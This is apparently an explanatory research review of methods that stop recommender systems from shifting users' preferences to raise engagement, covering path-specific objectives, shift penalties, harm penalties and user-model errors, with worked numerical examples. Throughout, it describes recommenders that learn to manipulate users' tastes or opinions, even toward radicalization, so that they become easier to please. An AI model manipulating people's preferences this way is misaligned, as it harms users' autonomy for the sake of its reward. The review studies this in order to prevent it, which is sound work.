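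A recommendation can affect later engagement along several causal paths. It may change what the user likes and also how often they visit. With what Farquhar and colleagues call a path-specific objective, the designer decides which paths count toward the reward. Their objective leaves out every effect that passes through preferences and keeps the rest. They treat preferences as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify which ones are desirable and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing them.

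### The calculation for one recommendation

The calculation has four steps:

1. Start from the user's current preferences and anything else that affects future engagement, such as how likely they are to return.
2. Predict how the preferences would develop under the baseline, which can be a trusted default recommender, an assumed rule for how tastes change, or the current preferences held constant.
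3. For each candidate item, simulate what happens next. The item can affect everything except preferences, which follow the baseline. The current policy makes the later recommendations.
4. Add up the engagement in each simulation and adjust the policy toward the item with the highest total.

The formal definition also subtracts the total for a default item, but that total is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change their ranking.

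In this invented example, a user visits today and may return tomorrow. Each total is today's engagement plus the chance of a return multiplied by tomorrow's engagement.

| Video shown today | Engagement today | Chance of return | Tomorrow's engagement, actual preferences | Tomorrow's engagement, baseline preferences | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe video | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
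| First episode of a cooking series | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A myopic recommender shows the recipe video, which has the highest engagement today. Ordinary long-horizon training favours the quarrel, because it gives the user a taste that the catalogue can satisfy perfectly. The path-specific objective still counts future rewards, so it favours the cooking series, which gets slightly less engagement today but ensures that the user returns.

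A platform cannot measure path-specific totals by experiment when effects last more than one step. It would have to observe someone who watched a quarrel and became less likely to return because of it, but whose tastes developed as if they had watched something else. The method therefore depends on a user model, which lets the designer set preferences directly in a simulation.

Carey and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler version, which rewards a system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts on those opinions. They suggest that one way to ensure this is to train the model on users who each saw only one post. On an existing platform, that would probably limit the data to the first post each new user saw.

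### No reason to change preferences or to preserve them

In the table, tomorrow's engagement under baseline preferences is the same for every video, because today's choice cannot affect the baseline. Scoring this way removes the reward for shifting the user's preferences but does not penalize the shift. If the quarrel video had engagement of 0.9 today, its path-specific total would be 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, and the recommender would show it even though it changes the user's tastes just as much as before.

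A path-specific objective also gives the recommender no incentive to hold preferences still. A penalty for distance from the initial preferences can reward a recommender for stopping a user's natural drift. Under a path-specific objective, stopping that drift does not raise the score, because the simulated user follows the baseline whatever happens to the real one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* also distinguishes having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. It considers the former often preferable, since people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

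Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with a puzzle in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective that fixes the person's position on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path. But if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. When the agent acted at random 10 percent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

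A recommender whose baseline is reset to current preferences would behave similarly. If it accidentally gave a user a new taste, it would keep serving that taste and have no incentive to restore the old one.

### Comparison with penalty weights that sum to 1

When the two penalty weights in Carroll and colleagues' objective sum to 1, the recommender's reward is only the value of the chosen items under the reference preferences. The objective then looks very much like a path-specific objective.

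The two are identical if they use the same reference, the recommender fixes the sequence of items in advance, and the user always returns and consumes whatever it shows. In the ten-step example, with the initial preferences as the reference, both give 5.0 for leaving the user's preferences alone and −4.0 for shifting them.

The penalized objective and the path-specific calculation can differ once later events depend on preferences. The penalized objective takes the items the user picks with their actual, possibly shifted preferences and rescores them with the reference preferences. In the path-specific calculation, the simulated user picks later items with baseline preferences, and later recommendations also depend on those preferences.

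In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users choose more predictably in some regions of the preference circle than in others. Suppose a user's reference preferences are at 0 degrees, and every slate is an even mix of items at 0 and 180 degrees. Under the simulation's choice rule, with a low predictability setting of 1, a user at 0 degrees picks an item at 0 degrees 88 percent of the time. If the recommender moved the user to 20 degrees, and the setting there were 4, the user would pick an item at 0 degrees more than 99.9 percent of the time. Scored by the reference preferences, the average chosen item is worth 0.76 without the shift and almost 1 with it, so the penalized recommender gains about 0.24 per step by moving the user, even though its objective gives current preferences no weight. The path-specific objective removes this gain because the simulated user stays at 0 degrees.

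In other cases, the penalized objective protects the user better. Suppose the viewer of the celebrity quarrel would pick another quarrel tomorrow, worth only 0.1 by their original tastes. Rescoring that choice lowers the first quarrel's total to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, compared with 0.70 under the path-specific objective. The penalized objective discourages the shift more because it counts the poor choices that follow.

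If a new taste makes someone visit more often, the extra visits can raise the penalized total, but the path-specific calculation leaves them out. Excluding them requires a user model that separates visits caused by the taste from visits caused directly by the video. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive to control one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, frequent visits could be a proxy for absorption in a single topic, so a recommender rewarded for return visits might choose much the same videos as one rewarded for shifting tastes.

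*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups both methods under its natural-shift objective. This grouping reasonably describes whose preferences are used to evaluate the outcome, but the methods can still create different incentives, as the mixed-slate example shows.

### The content recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in an adapted version of the news simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in which recommendations affect both users' interests and how often they return. The simulation had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 copies of the environment, and ran for 2,000 steps with 10 recommendations per step. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks.

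The incentive to shift users' preferences came from population-based training, not from the networks' own training, which did not account for future effects. Every ten steps, population-based training compared the networks and replaced the worst with copies of the best. A network whose users had become easier to predict scored better, so it was more likely to be copied. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for this selection, computing it as if users had baseline preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can remove an incentive created by selection, but does not show how well it would work with a recommender trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning.

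Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced drift without much effect on recommendation accuracy, and the extra calculation added less than 15 percent to training time.

The small effect on accuracy may not carry over to settings where shifting users' preferences increases engagement more. In the ten-step example, a recommender that does not shift the user's preferences gives up 1.9 of a possible 6.9 units of engagement, or about 28 percent.

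User loyalty changed about as fast as before. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this result because they consider it acceptable for a system to build loyalty through good service. But a recommender can also become more accurate by losing users whose clicks it cannot predict, and this objective does not remove the incentive to do so. A designer who objects to that would have to treat the mix of users as delicate too.

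### Context swapping

The experiment also included context swapping, a remedy that *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* had proposed. Context swapping trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to another copy at each step. If a recommender makes one group of users more predictable, another recommender gets the benefit.

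The 2020 paper first tested context swapping in a game where cooperating lowers a learner's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should never cooperate, but selection among large populations often produced learners that did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. With only ten learners and selection at every step, however, cooperation was still as high as 20 percent.

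In the news simulation, the same paper found that swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of drift when combined with selection. Farquhar and colleagues found that it slowed drift at first and increased it later. They attribute both effects to how well the networks learned. A network that encounters a different population at every step takes longer to find each user type's favourite articles. But the variety also keeps the network from fitting one population too closely, which eventually makes it more accurate. It then shows users those favourites more often, and their interest in them grows faster.

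Farquhar and colleagues also criticize context swapping on two grounds. A learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it. The copies also become less alike during training, so the population a learner moves to is no longer a good comparison for the one it left. The second problem was probably more important in this experiment, because with 20 copies and selection every ten steps, a learner moving through the copies in order would not return to the same copy between selections.

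### When accurate recommendations cause the shift

Removing a recommender's incentive to influence preferences makes it safe only if those preferences are "stable". Farquhar and colleagues call preferences stable when unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

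Preferences in the news simulation are not stable. Each time users see a type of article, their interest in it rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales their interests to a vector of length one. Suppose a user type starts with equal interest in all ten types of article, and the recommender happens to keep showing one of them. These rules give approximately the following results:

| Times shown | Chance of a click | Shift from initial preferences | Cosine distance |
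|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 degrees | 0 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 15 degrees | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 53 degrees | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 67 degrees | 0.62 |

After the first showing, users slightly prefer the article type to any other, so the most accurate choice is to show it again. The same happens with the short comic clips under myopic training. The experiment allowed an average of about 2,000 recommendations per user type, which is enough for drift of this size.

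Random recommendations cause drift in a different way. On average, they raise every interest equally, so they gradually even out uneven tastes. The average push is about a third as strong as when a recommender always shows one type of article.

The path-specific objective could therefore slow the drift but not stop it. To slow it much further, the recommender would have to show favourites less often, and a designer would need to penalise or limit the shift itself to make that happen.

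It is unclear how stable real preferences are. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think independently and are influenced from many directions, but they acknowledge that this is hard to prove. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarized. This suggests that ordinary use of the platform had affected their political attitudes. But the people who lost access also consumed less news, and the study doesn't show whether an incentive to polarize users played any part.

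Farquhar and colleagues also describe an unstable case in which the content a user finds most interesting, given their current worldview, would radicalize them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which scoring by unshaped preferences favours a harmful change. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI assistant scored by his initial preferences encourages him to write poetry, and continues to do so after he becomes a poet and values each further step at −10.

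*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a constraint that could rule this out. It would allow a policy only if the person, judging by their preferences at the end, would not be too dissatisfied with how things had gone. Derek's case would probably fail this test. But the system may have shaped those final preferences, so it could pass by persuading people to approve of what it did. The paper combines the constraint with others, including a limit on manipulation, and does not test them.

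### Restoring the incentive by selection

A company could also bring back the incentive to shift preferences after training if it trains several recommenders with path-specific objectives, tries each on users for some months and keeps the one with the highest engagement. The comparison uses preferences that the recommenders have already shaped, so it favours any recommender that happened to make its users easier to please. Selection had this effect in the news simulation, where it sped up drift among networks that had learned only to predict the next click.

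The incentive to shift preferences could also arise when a company chooses an interface. *Constructive Alignment* separates what an AI system chooses to show from how designers present it, and both can affect preferences. A path-specific objective for the recommender covers only the recommender's own choices. To avoid the incentive, the company would also have to compare recommenders and interfaces by engagement under baseline preferences.

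## Training with the penalty and what it costs in engagement

To compute a shift penalty, a designer needs to know a user's current preferences and what they would have been under the reference trajectory, but platforms record neither. Carroll and colleagues estimate both with models fitted to past slates and choices, then train the recommender on simulated users.

### Fitting a user model to past choices

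The user model is a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences. It takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about their preferences at the next step. The designer trains it to predict choices. An assumed choice model converts the belief and the next slate into a probability for each item, and training raises the probability of the item the user picked.

In the choice model that Carroll and colleagues use, the probability that a user with preferences u picks item x is proportional to

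p(x) exp(β u · x)

where p(x) is the item's share of the slate and β sets how predictably users pick what they like. Suppose a slate is half cooking and half football, and the user cares only about cooking. They pick cooking 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and 98 percent of the time if β is 4.

The designer has to assume a choice model because choices alone may not reveal both a user's preferences and their β. Someone who picks cooking 73 percent of the time might care only about cooking and have a β of 1, or they might have mixed tastes, 35 degrees from pure cooking, and a β of 4. The Baum-Welch algorithm can jointly estimate how hidden states change and how they produce observations. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, it assumes that hidden states change linearly and that the designer knows how many dimensions they have.

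The data consisted of 10,000 simulated interactions, each ten steps long. Carroll and colleagues fitted the models to 7,500 of them and used the rest to check predictions. In half of the interactions, a recommender picked each slate at random from a set of slates that each leaned toward one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80 percent of the time and a slate from that set otherwise. The reference, called the random recommender, always shows the even mix, so about 40 percent of the steps in the data used the same slate as the reference. A platform that had never shown the even mix would have to extrapolate further.

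### Estimating the same user's counterfactual preferences

The user model can predict how current users would respond to a new policy. The penalty also requires counterfactual preferences, those a user would have had if a different recommender had served them from the start. No dataset contains these, because each user has only one history. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks, one to infer a user's initial preferences and one to predict how those preferences would have developed.

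The initial-preference network reads a user's slates and choices from the second step onward and learns to predict the first choice. The designer has to hide the first choice during this step, since the network could otherwise just copy it. Afterwards, Bayes' rule adds the missing evidence back:

P(u₀ | all choices) ∝ P(first choice | u₀) × P(u₀ | later choices)

Suppose a user's later choices suggest a 70 percent chance that they started by caring only about cooking and a 30 percent chance that they cared only about football. Their first choice, from a slate split evenly between the two, was football. If β is 1, a cooking fan would choose football 27 percent of the time and a football fan 73 percent of the time. The probability that the user started as a cooking fan therefore falls to 46 percent.

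The counterfactual network starts from this belief and learns to reconstruct the user's actual history. To do this well, it has to learn how preferences develop from a given starting point. The designer can then give it the slates that the reference recommender would have shown.

In general, this requires simulating many histories and averaging the preferences over them, because what a recommender shows next depends on what the user picked before. Carroll and colleagues could skip the simulation because their random recommender does not respond to users. They gave the network a series of even mixes and trained it to output the resulting preferences directly. A reference policy that responds to users, such as an older version of the platform's own recommender, would need the full simulation.

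The counterfactual network receives only a belief about a user's initial preferences, although other factors can affect how tastes develop. The simulated users' preferences also depend on what content they expect to see, but they all start with the same expectation, so the network does not need it as an input. Real users probably start with different expectations, and the method would miss any effect of those differences that their initial preferences do not reflect.

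### The training loop

With these models in place, each step of a simulated interaction goes as follows:

1. The recommender picks a slate based on the history so far, and the user model simulates a choice.
2. The initial-preference network estimates the simulated user's initial preferences from that history.
3. The counterfactual network estimates what this user's preferences would be by now under random slates.
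4. The program scores the chosen item by the current, initial and natural-shift preferences, and combines the three scores into a reward. (This is the step where the printed pseudocode adds the distance, although the stated objective subtracts it.)

After a batch of interactions, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward slates that led to more reward. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. They set the discount factor γ to 0 for myopic training and 0.99 for long-horizon training. At 0.99, the reward at the tenth step counts for 91 percent of its full value.

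The recommender's slates affect what the initial-preference network infers, and therefore the penalty. If the user model is accurate, the recommender can't gain from this on average, because the estimates are correct on average whatever it shows. If the model is inaccurate, the recommender could learn to show slates that make users' initial preferences look closer to their current ones.

Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop. The problem was very small, though, with 36 kinds of content arranged around a circle and six slates to choose from.

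### Simulated users who are worth shifting

The simulated users start with preferences around 130 degrees. Their predictability β varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. If a slate is an even mix of everything, average engagement per step is about 0.45 for a user with a β of 1 and about 0.86 for a user with a β of 4. If the recommender can centre a slate on the user's tastes, the averages are closer, at about 0.74 and 0.89 for slates as broad as the ones it had available.

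Users adapt their preferences to the content they expect to see. They score each possible new set of preferences by the engagement it would bring, giving 90 percent of the weight to their current preferences and 10 percent to the new ones. The higher a set scores, the more likely the user is to adopt it. If a recommender keeps showing content near 270 degrees, users come to expect more of it, and their preferences tend to shift toward it.

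Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences. The engagement lost to the penalty therefore depends partly on how large that increase could be. If the peak at 270 degrees had been lower, the unpenalized recommender would have gained less by moving users there, and the penalty would probably have reduced engagement less.

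The choice of slates also matters. Carroll and colleagues let the recommender choose from six, each a bell curve centred on one direction with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. (The appendix gives the centres as 0, 60 and so on up to 260 and 320, which are not evenly spaced, so their exact positions are unclear.) The even mix was not one of the six, so the recommender could not copy the random recommender. The cubing rule by which users form expectations also narrows a spread of 60 degrees to about 35, so every available slate pushed users toward some part of the circle. With a neutral slate, the recommender might have kept preferences near the reference while losing less engagement.

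### Engagement with and without the penalty

Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and calculated beliefs about preferences from the simulation's true rules. This method, which they call oracle training, separates the effect of the penalty from errors in the fitted models. Oracle evaluation scores the finished policies the same way. The table shows total engagement for the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 interactions. The penalized recommenders gave equal weight to the three scores.

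| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender's items scored close to zero by users' initial preferences, about what unrelated items would score. With the penalty, they scored 6.21, and the natural-shift score rose by 5.66.

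The penalty reduced ordinary engagement from 7.49 under unpenalized long-horizon training to 5.28, a loss of 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss "slight", which better fits the 8 percent loss relative to unpenalized myopic training. A company that already trains over a long horizon would face the larger loss, and companies seem to care about far smaller differences. Kuaishou launched its two-stage recommender across the platform after a test in which watch time rose by about a third of one percent.

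Neither percentage can be read as a loss of clicks or viewing time, because a real platform's measures have a different zero point. Engagement here would be zero on average if users picked at random from an even mix, so a 30 percent fall in this score could correspond to a larger or smaller fall in viewing time. Carroll and colleagues also do not report engagement under the random recommender, which would show how much of the value of personalization remains under the penalty.

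The penalized long-horizon recommender lost some current engagement by serving tastes that users had partly left behind, as one would expect when two thirds of the reward comes from the reference preferences. A lighter penalty might have prevented the most drastic shifts with less loss of engagement.

The penalized myopic recommender did better than the unpenalized one on all three scores, including a 9 percent gain in ordinary engagement. Myopic training does not optimize for later engagement, so changing what the recommender shows can raise the total by accident. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of the penalized myopic system "somewhat arbitrary", so the same gain may not occur elsewhere.

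The standard errors are all below 0.1, so 1,000 interactions were enough to measure these four policies precisely. The standard errors do not measure how much the results would vary if someone retrained the recommenders from a different random start.

### What the summed score can establish

Carroll and colleagues sum the three scores and find that the unpenalized long-horizon policy does 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which does 40 percent worse than the penalized long-horizon policy. But the penalized policy was trained to maximize this same sum, apart from a slight discount on later rewards, so its high total mainly shows that the training worked. A measure that was not part of the reward, such as the angle between users' final preferences and each reference, would be more informative. In the paper's plots, the penalized policy keeps preferences closer to both references, but the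 paper gives no numerical measure of this.

A policy could also score well on both references fairly easily, because users start around 130 degrees and naturally shift toward 80. An item halfway between, at 105 degrees, scores about 0.91 on either. The unpenalized recommenders tended toward the region at 270 degrees, which is far from both. If users had naturally drifted toward 270 degrees, the initial preferences and the natural shift would have favoured very different items, and no policy could have scored well on both.

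### Scoring the same policies at other weights

Carroll and colleagues tested only one penalty weight, but their results make it possible to score the same four policies at others. If both penalties have weight ν, a policy's score is R − ν(D₀ + Dₙ), where D₀ and Dₙ are the distances from the initial preferences and the natural shift. The figures above give:

- Myopic, no penalty: 5.71 − 7.42ν
- Long-horizon, no penalty: 7.49 − 16.15ν
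- Myopic, penalized: 6.20 − 5.69ν
- Long-horizon, penalized: 5.28 + 0.22ν

The last score rises with ν because this policy's total distance is slightly negative. The table shows the scores at several weights.

| Weight ν of each penalty | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| 0.10 | 4.97 | 5.88 | 5.63 | 5.30 |
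| 0.14 | 4.67 | 5.23 | 5.40 | 5.31 |
| 0.20 | 4.23 | 4.26 | 5.06 | 5.32 |
| 0.33 | 3.24 | 2.11 | 4.30 | 5.35 |

The unpenalized long-horizon policy is best when the weight ν is below about 0.12, the penalized myopic policy is best from there to about 0.16, and the penalized long-horizon policy is best above that. The weights that Carroll and colleagues used correspond to ν = 1/3, about twice the second threshold. If the weight on current engagement is instead fixed at 1, as in the paper's reduced objective, the two thresholds are about 0.16 and 0.23.

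Someone who weighs a unit of distance from each reference at only a tenth of a unit of engagement would therefore prefer the recommender that shifts users the most. The table cannot show how a recommender trained with that weight would behave, because three of these policies had a different objective or planned only one step ahead, and the fourth did not use the penalty.

Retraining could improve the scores considerably. At ν = 0.14, the best of the four policies scores 5.40. If the unpenalized and penalized long-horizon policies are the best possible ones for their own weights, ν = 0 and ν = 1/3, then no policy can score more than about 6.59 at ν = 0.14. That limit lies on the straight line between their scores at those weights. Each policy's score is linear in ν, so a policy above the line would have to beat one of the two at its own weight. The gap between 5.40 and 6.59 leaves open whether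 a policy trained with a moderate weight would retain much more engagement than the penalized long-horizon policy did, or hardly any more.

A company could also reach a compromise without retraining by randomly assigning users to the two long-horizon policies. If 36 percent of users got the unpenalized one, the average distance would match that of the penalized myopic policy, and average engagement would be about 6.08, compared with 6.20 for the myopic policy. But those 36 percent would undergo the full preference shift. To find a true trade-off curve, a researcher would have to train recommenders at a range of penalty weights, preferably several times at each weight, and plot engagement against distance.

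### A penalty on harm that costs few clicks

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, measure a related trade-off, between clicks and exposure to harmful content. Their recommender never shows harmful items. But a user who rejects its recommendations picks something from the whole internet, and that can be harmful. The recommender maximizes

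(probability of a click) − λ × (probability of harm)

where λ is the weight on harm. Users' preferences move toward whatever they consume, while their original tastes pull them back, and the objective counts clicks and harm at the point where preferences settle.

If preferences never changed, this penalty would have no effect. Harm can occur only when the user rejects the recommendations, so the policy that gets the most clicks would also cause the least harm, whatever λ is. Chee and colleagues prove this and warn that a recommender that treats users as static may appear to account for harm while only maximizing clicks. A shift penalty would also have no effect if the user model kept preferences fixed, because the distance from the initial preferences would be zero for every policy.

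To account for preference change, Chee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the final preferences, and adjust both together. A natural alternative is to switch between finding the best policy for the current preferences and updating the preferences to fit that policy. But each policy step then takes preferences as fixed, so it ignores λ as before. Chee and colleagues prove that the result of this alternative can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

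The methods were tested on films, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. User and film profiles came from real ratings, but the users' responses were simulated. A film counted as harmful if its IMDb parental guide had a "Severe" rating in any category. In each table cell, the first number is the probability of a click and the second is the probability of harm, both at λ = 100.

| Genre | Policy and preferences adjusted together | Alternating steps | Preferences treated as fixed |
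|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 / 0.055 | 0.774 / 0.070 | 0.778 / 0.071 |
| Adventure | 0.676 / 0.041 | 0.666 / 0.045 | 0.645 / 0.048 |
| Comedy | 0.717 / 0.045 | 0.684 / 0.054 | 0.645 / 0.062 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 / 0.034 | 0.662 / 0.034 | 0.603 / 0.040 |
| Science fiction | 0.812 / 0.037 | 0.742 / 0.055 | 0.749 / 0.054 |

The joint method usually produced more clicks and less harm than the alternating method. Chee and colleagues write that it did so in every genre, but in fantasy the alternating method got slightly more clicks with the same harm. These comparisons also mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of a better optimization method. The best test of how the penalty affects clicks is to raise λ from zero within the joint method, and doing so barely changed clicks or harm.

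A penalty on preference shift is likely to reduce engagement more than a penalty on harm does. In this model, more clicks mean less harm, so raising engagement and reducing harm are mostly compatible. A shift penalty works directly against engagement whenever the extra engagement comes from the shift. The joint method relies on preference change. It recommends films that users will become more likely to click on, and its advantage shrinks when their original tastes influence them more strongly. Adding a shift penalty would remove some of that advantage.

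### Later models of the trade-off

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) combines click-through rate with a penalty on polarization, using a weight γ to balance the two. The method doesn't need a model of how opinions change, because it learns from clicks, but it assumes that opinions settle before each new recommendation. It penalizes extreme opinions whether or not the recommender caused them. A recommender would therefore incur the penalty for serving a person with long-held extreme views, but could avoid it when moving someone from one moderate opinion to an opposing one.

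*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* considers users who limit their own drift by becoming less likely to click as their opinions drift. It derives bounds on how much less these users consume, and how much less they drift, than they would with a fixed probability of clicking. These results are theoretical and do not measure what real users give up.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 paper's penalty is in Mariano and Frasca (2026), *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. They penalize the distance between people's opinions and the opinions they would settle on without any recommendations. This resembles a natural-shift reference, except that the comparison is with no recommender at all. They also penalize polarization and the effort of making strong recommendations. An opinion x and a recommendation's stance u can each be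 any positive or negative number, and engagement is their product, xu.

Mariano and Frasca show that the recommender is well behaved if

deviation weight + polarization weight > (engagement weight)² / (4 × effort weight)

for a single user and topic. If the weight on engagement is too large, the best policy may push opinions toward ever greater extremes, or there may be no best policy. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) likewise finds that minimizing the stated cost no longer guarantees stable opinions once this kind of condition fails.

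To see where the condition comes from, suppose the engagement weight is 3, the effort weight is 1 and the polarization weight is close to zero. For a given opinion x, engagement minus effort is 3xu − u², which peaks at 2.25x² when u = 1.5x. The penalty for deviation also grows with the square of the opinion. If the penalty's weight is below 2.25, the gain from an extreme opinion can grow faster than the penalty.

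Their formulas can also give a simple trade-off curve. Take one user who would settle on an opinion of 1 if left alone, and whose own beliefs pull half as strongly as the recommendations do. With the weights above, the results in the long run are:

| Weight on deviation | Final opinion | Final engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 or less | No limit | No limit |
| 4.5 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
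| 22.5 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Extremely large | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the penalty weight from 4.5 to 9 reduces the shift by two thirds and engagement by 60 percent. Further increases reduce both by smaller amounts. The curve is steep because engagement rises without limit as opinions get stronger. In the circle model, engagement cannot exceed 1 per step, so it could not grow without limit even if the penalty were too weak.

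A follow-up, Mariano and Frasca (2026), *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, includes a numerical study of a different trade-off, between performance and how much of the network each recommendation takes into account. The best controller for the whole network may need everyone's opinions as input for each recommendation, and the study compares it with controllers that use only some of them. A platform would face the same trade-off if it tried to penalize shifts that spread between friends, because one user's reference trajectory would then depend on the estimated opinions of many others.

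## What happens when the user model is wrong

The recommender's penalty depends on estimated preferences, so it limits real preference shift only if the estimates are roughly right. The oracle results came from a simulation in which Carroll and colleagues knew exactly how users choose and how their preferences change. On a real platform, the designer has only a fitted user model, which can go wrong in four ways. Designers usually test how well the model predicts past choices that were kept out of its training data, but this misses some of the errors.

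| Error | Example | Do held-out choices reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice model | The model treats long viewing as a sign of liking, but people watch from impulse | Often, if the designer compares it with a better choice model |
| Several beliefs fit the same choices | Everyone likes cooking and football equally, or half the users like only one and half only the other | No |
| Too little data on the new policy | The new recommender shows one kind of content for weeks, which no earlier recommender did | No, because the held-out choices also come from earlier recommenders |
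| Wrong preference dynamics | The model predicts growing interest where people would get bored | Only if past users saw similar sequences of content |

### Errors in the choice model

Carroll and colleagues tested a wrong choice model by changing β, which sets how predictably users pick what they like. The true β varies with a user's preferences, and they fitted models that assumed a different pattern of values. Estimates of users' next preferences remained about as good as the oracle's, and the error affected estimates of initial preferences even less. Making the choice model less accurate worsened the results, but the researchers do not report how much error the method can tolerate.

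The test covers a fairly mild error, because the assumed rule still had the right form. It also measures only the accuracy of the estimates. Carroll and colleagues did not train a penalized recommender with the faulty choice model, so it is unclear how the error would have affected the recommender's behaviour.

A wrong β can make a change in how carefully a user browses look like a change in their preferences. Suppose every slate is half cooking and half football. A user who cares only about cooking browses carelessly at first, with a β of 1, then pays more attention, and β rises to 4. A model that assumes a β of 4 throughout would infer that the user's preferences began 35 degrees from pure cooking and then moved all the way there, and the recommender would incur a penalty for this shift even though the user's preferences never changed.

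More varied slates would help expose this mistake. If a third of the slate were gardening, which neither kind of user cares about, a careless cooking fan would pick it 21 percent of the time, but a user with the mixed tastes the model inferred would pick it only 3 percent. Carroll and colleagues found that more accurate choice models predicted held-out choices better, so a designer with held-out data could compare several models and keep the one that predicts best.

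Sometimes the user model also gets the form of the choice rule wrong. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user decides deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they stay. They stay for 1/α steps on average, where α depends on the user and the content, and their reward does not depend on how long they stay. If α is 0.5 for a documentary and 0.05 for a feed of short clips, the user spends on average 2 steps on the documentary and 20 on the clips, even if they value the documentary more.

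A user model fitted to viewing time would infer a strong preference for clips. It would probably infer the same about the user's initial preferences, since impulse affected their earlier viewing too. The distance from those preferences would then stay near zero however many clips the recommender showed, and the penalty would have no effect.

The paper also examines how far ahead users must look to align an algorithm with their own interests. A user with enough foresight might skip a video they would enjoy because watching it would lead to more recommendations like it. A user model that treats every skip as dislike would wrongly infer that this user dislikes the video.

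A user model can also be wrong about users who limit their own drift. In simulations by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, users who cut back their clicking drifted less than users who clicked at a fixed rate. A model fitted to fixed-rate users would therefore predict too much drift for those who cut back, and could wrongly infer from their falling click rate that they had lost interest.

### Several beliefs that fit the same choices

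Even with the right choice model, choices may not reveal preferences. Suppose a group of users picks cooking half the time from slates split evenly between cooking and football. They may all like the two equally, or half may care only about cooking and half only about football. If β is 1, the predicted rate of choosing cooking is 50 percent in both cases.

The penalty differs, though. A cooking video has a value of 0.71 to each user under the first belief and an average value of 0.50 under the second. If these beliefs are the reference and a recommender has since turned a user into a pure cooking fan, the distance per cooking video is 0.29 under the first and 0.50 under the second.

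Repeated choices by the same person can distinguish the two beliefs if that person's tastes stay the same. Someone who cares about only one of the two subjects would make the same choice twice in a row 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who likes both. But if the model allows tastes to change, a rate of 50 percent is also consistent with fans of a single subject, some of whom switched subjects between the first choice and the second.

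Carroll and colleagues found that this ambiguity caused no problem in their simulation. They attribute this to the form of the model's output, which combines a few smooth curves around a circle. That form suited the simulated users, whose preferences mostly clustered in one or two regions. Real preferences have many more dimensions, and a designer would not know in advance what form to assume.

The content a platform recommends also limits what it can learn about users. In an example from *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, a user's opinion x and a recommendation's position p both range from −1 to 1, and the chance of a click is ½ + ½xp. A neutral recommendation (p = 0) gets a click half the time whatever the user's opinion, so in this model the platform learns nothing about opinions from clicks on neutral content.

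### Estimated and true scores

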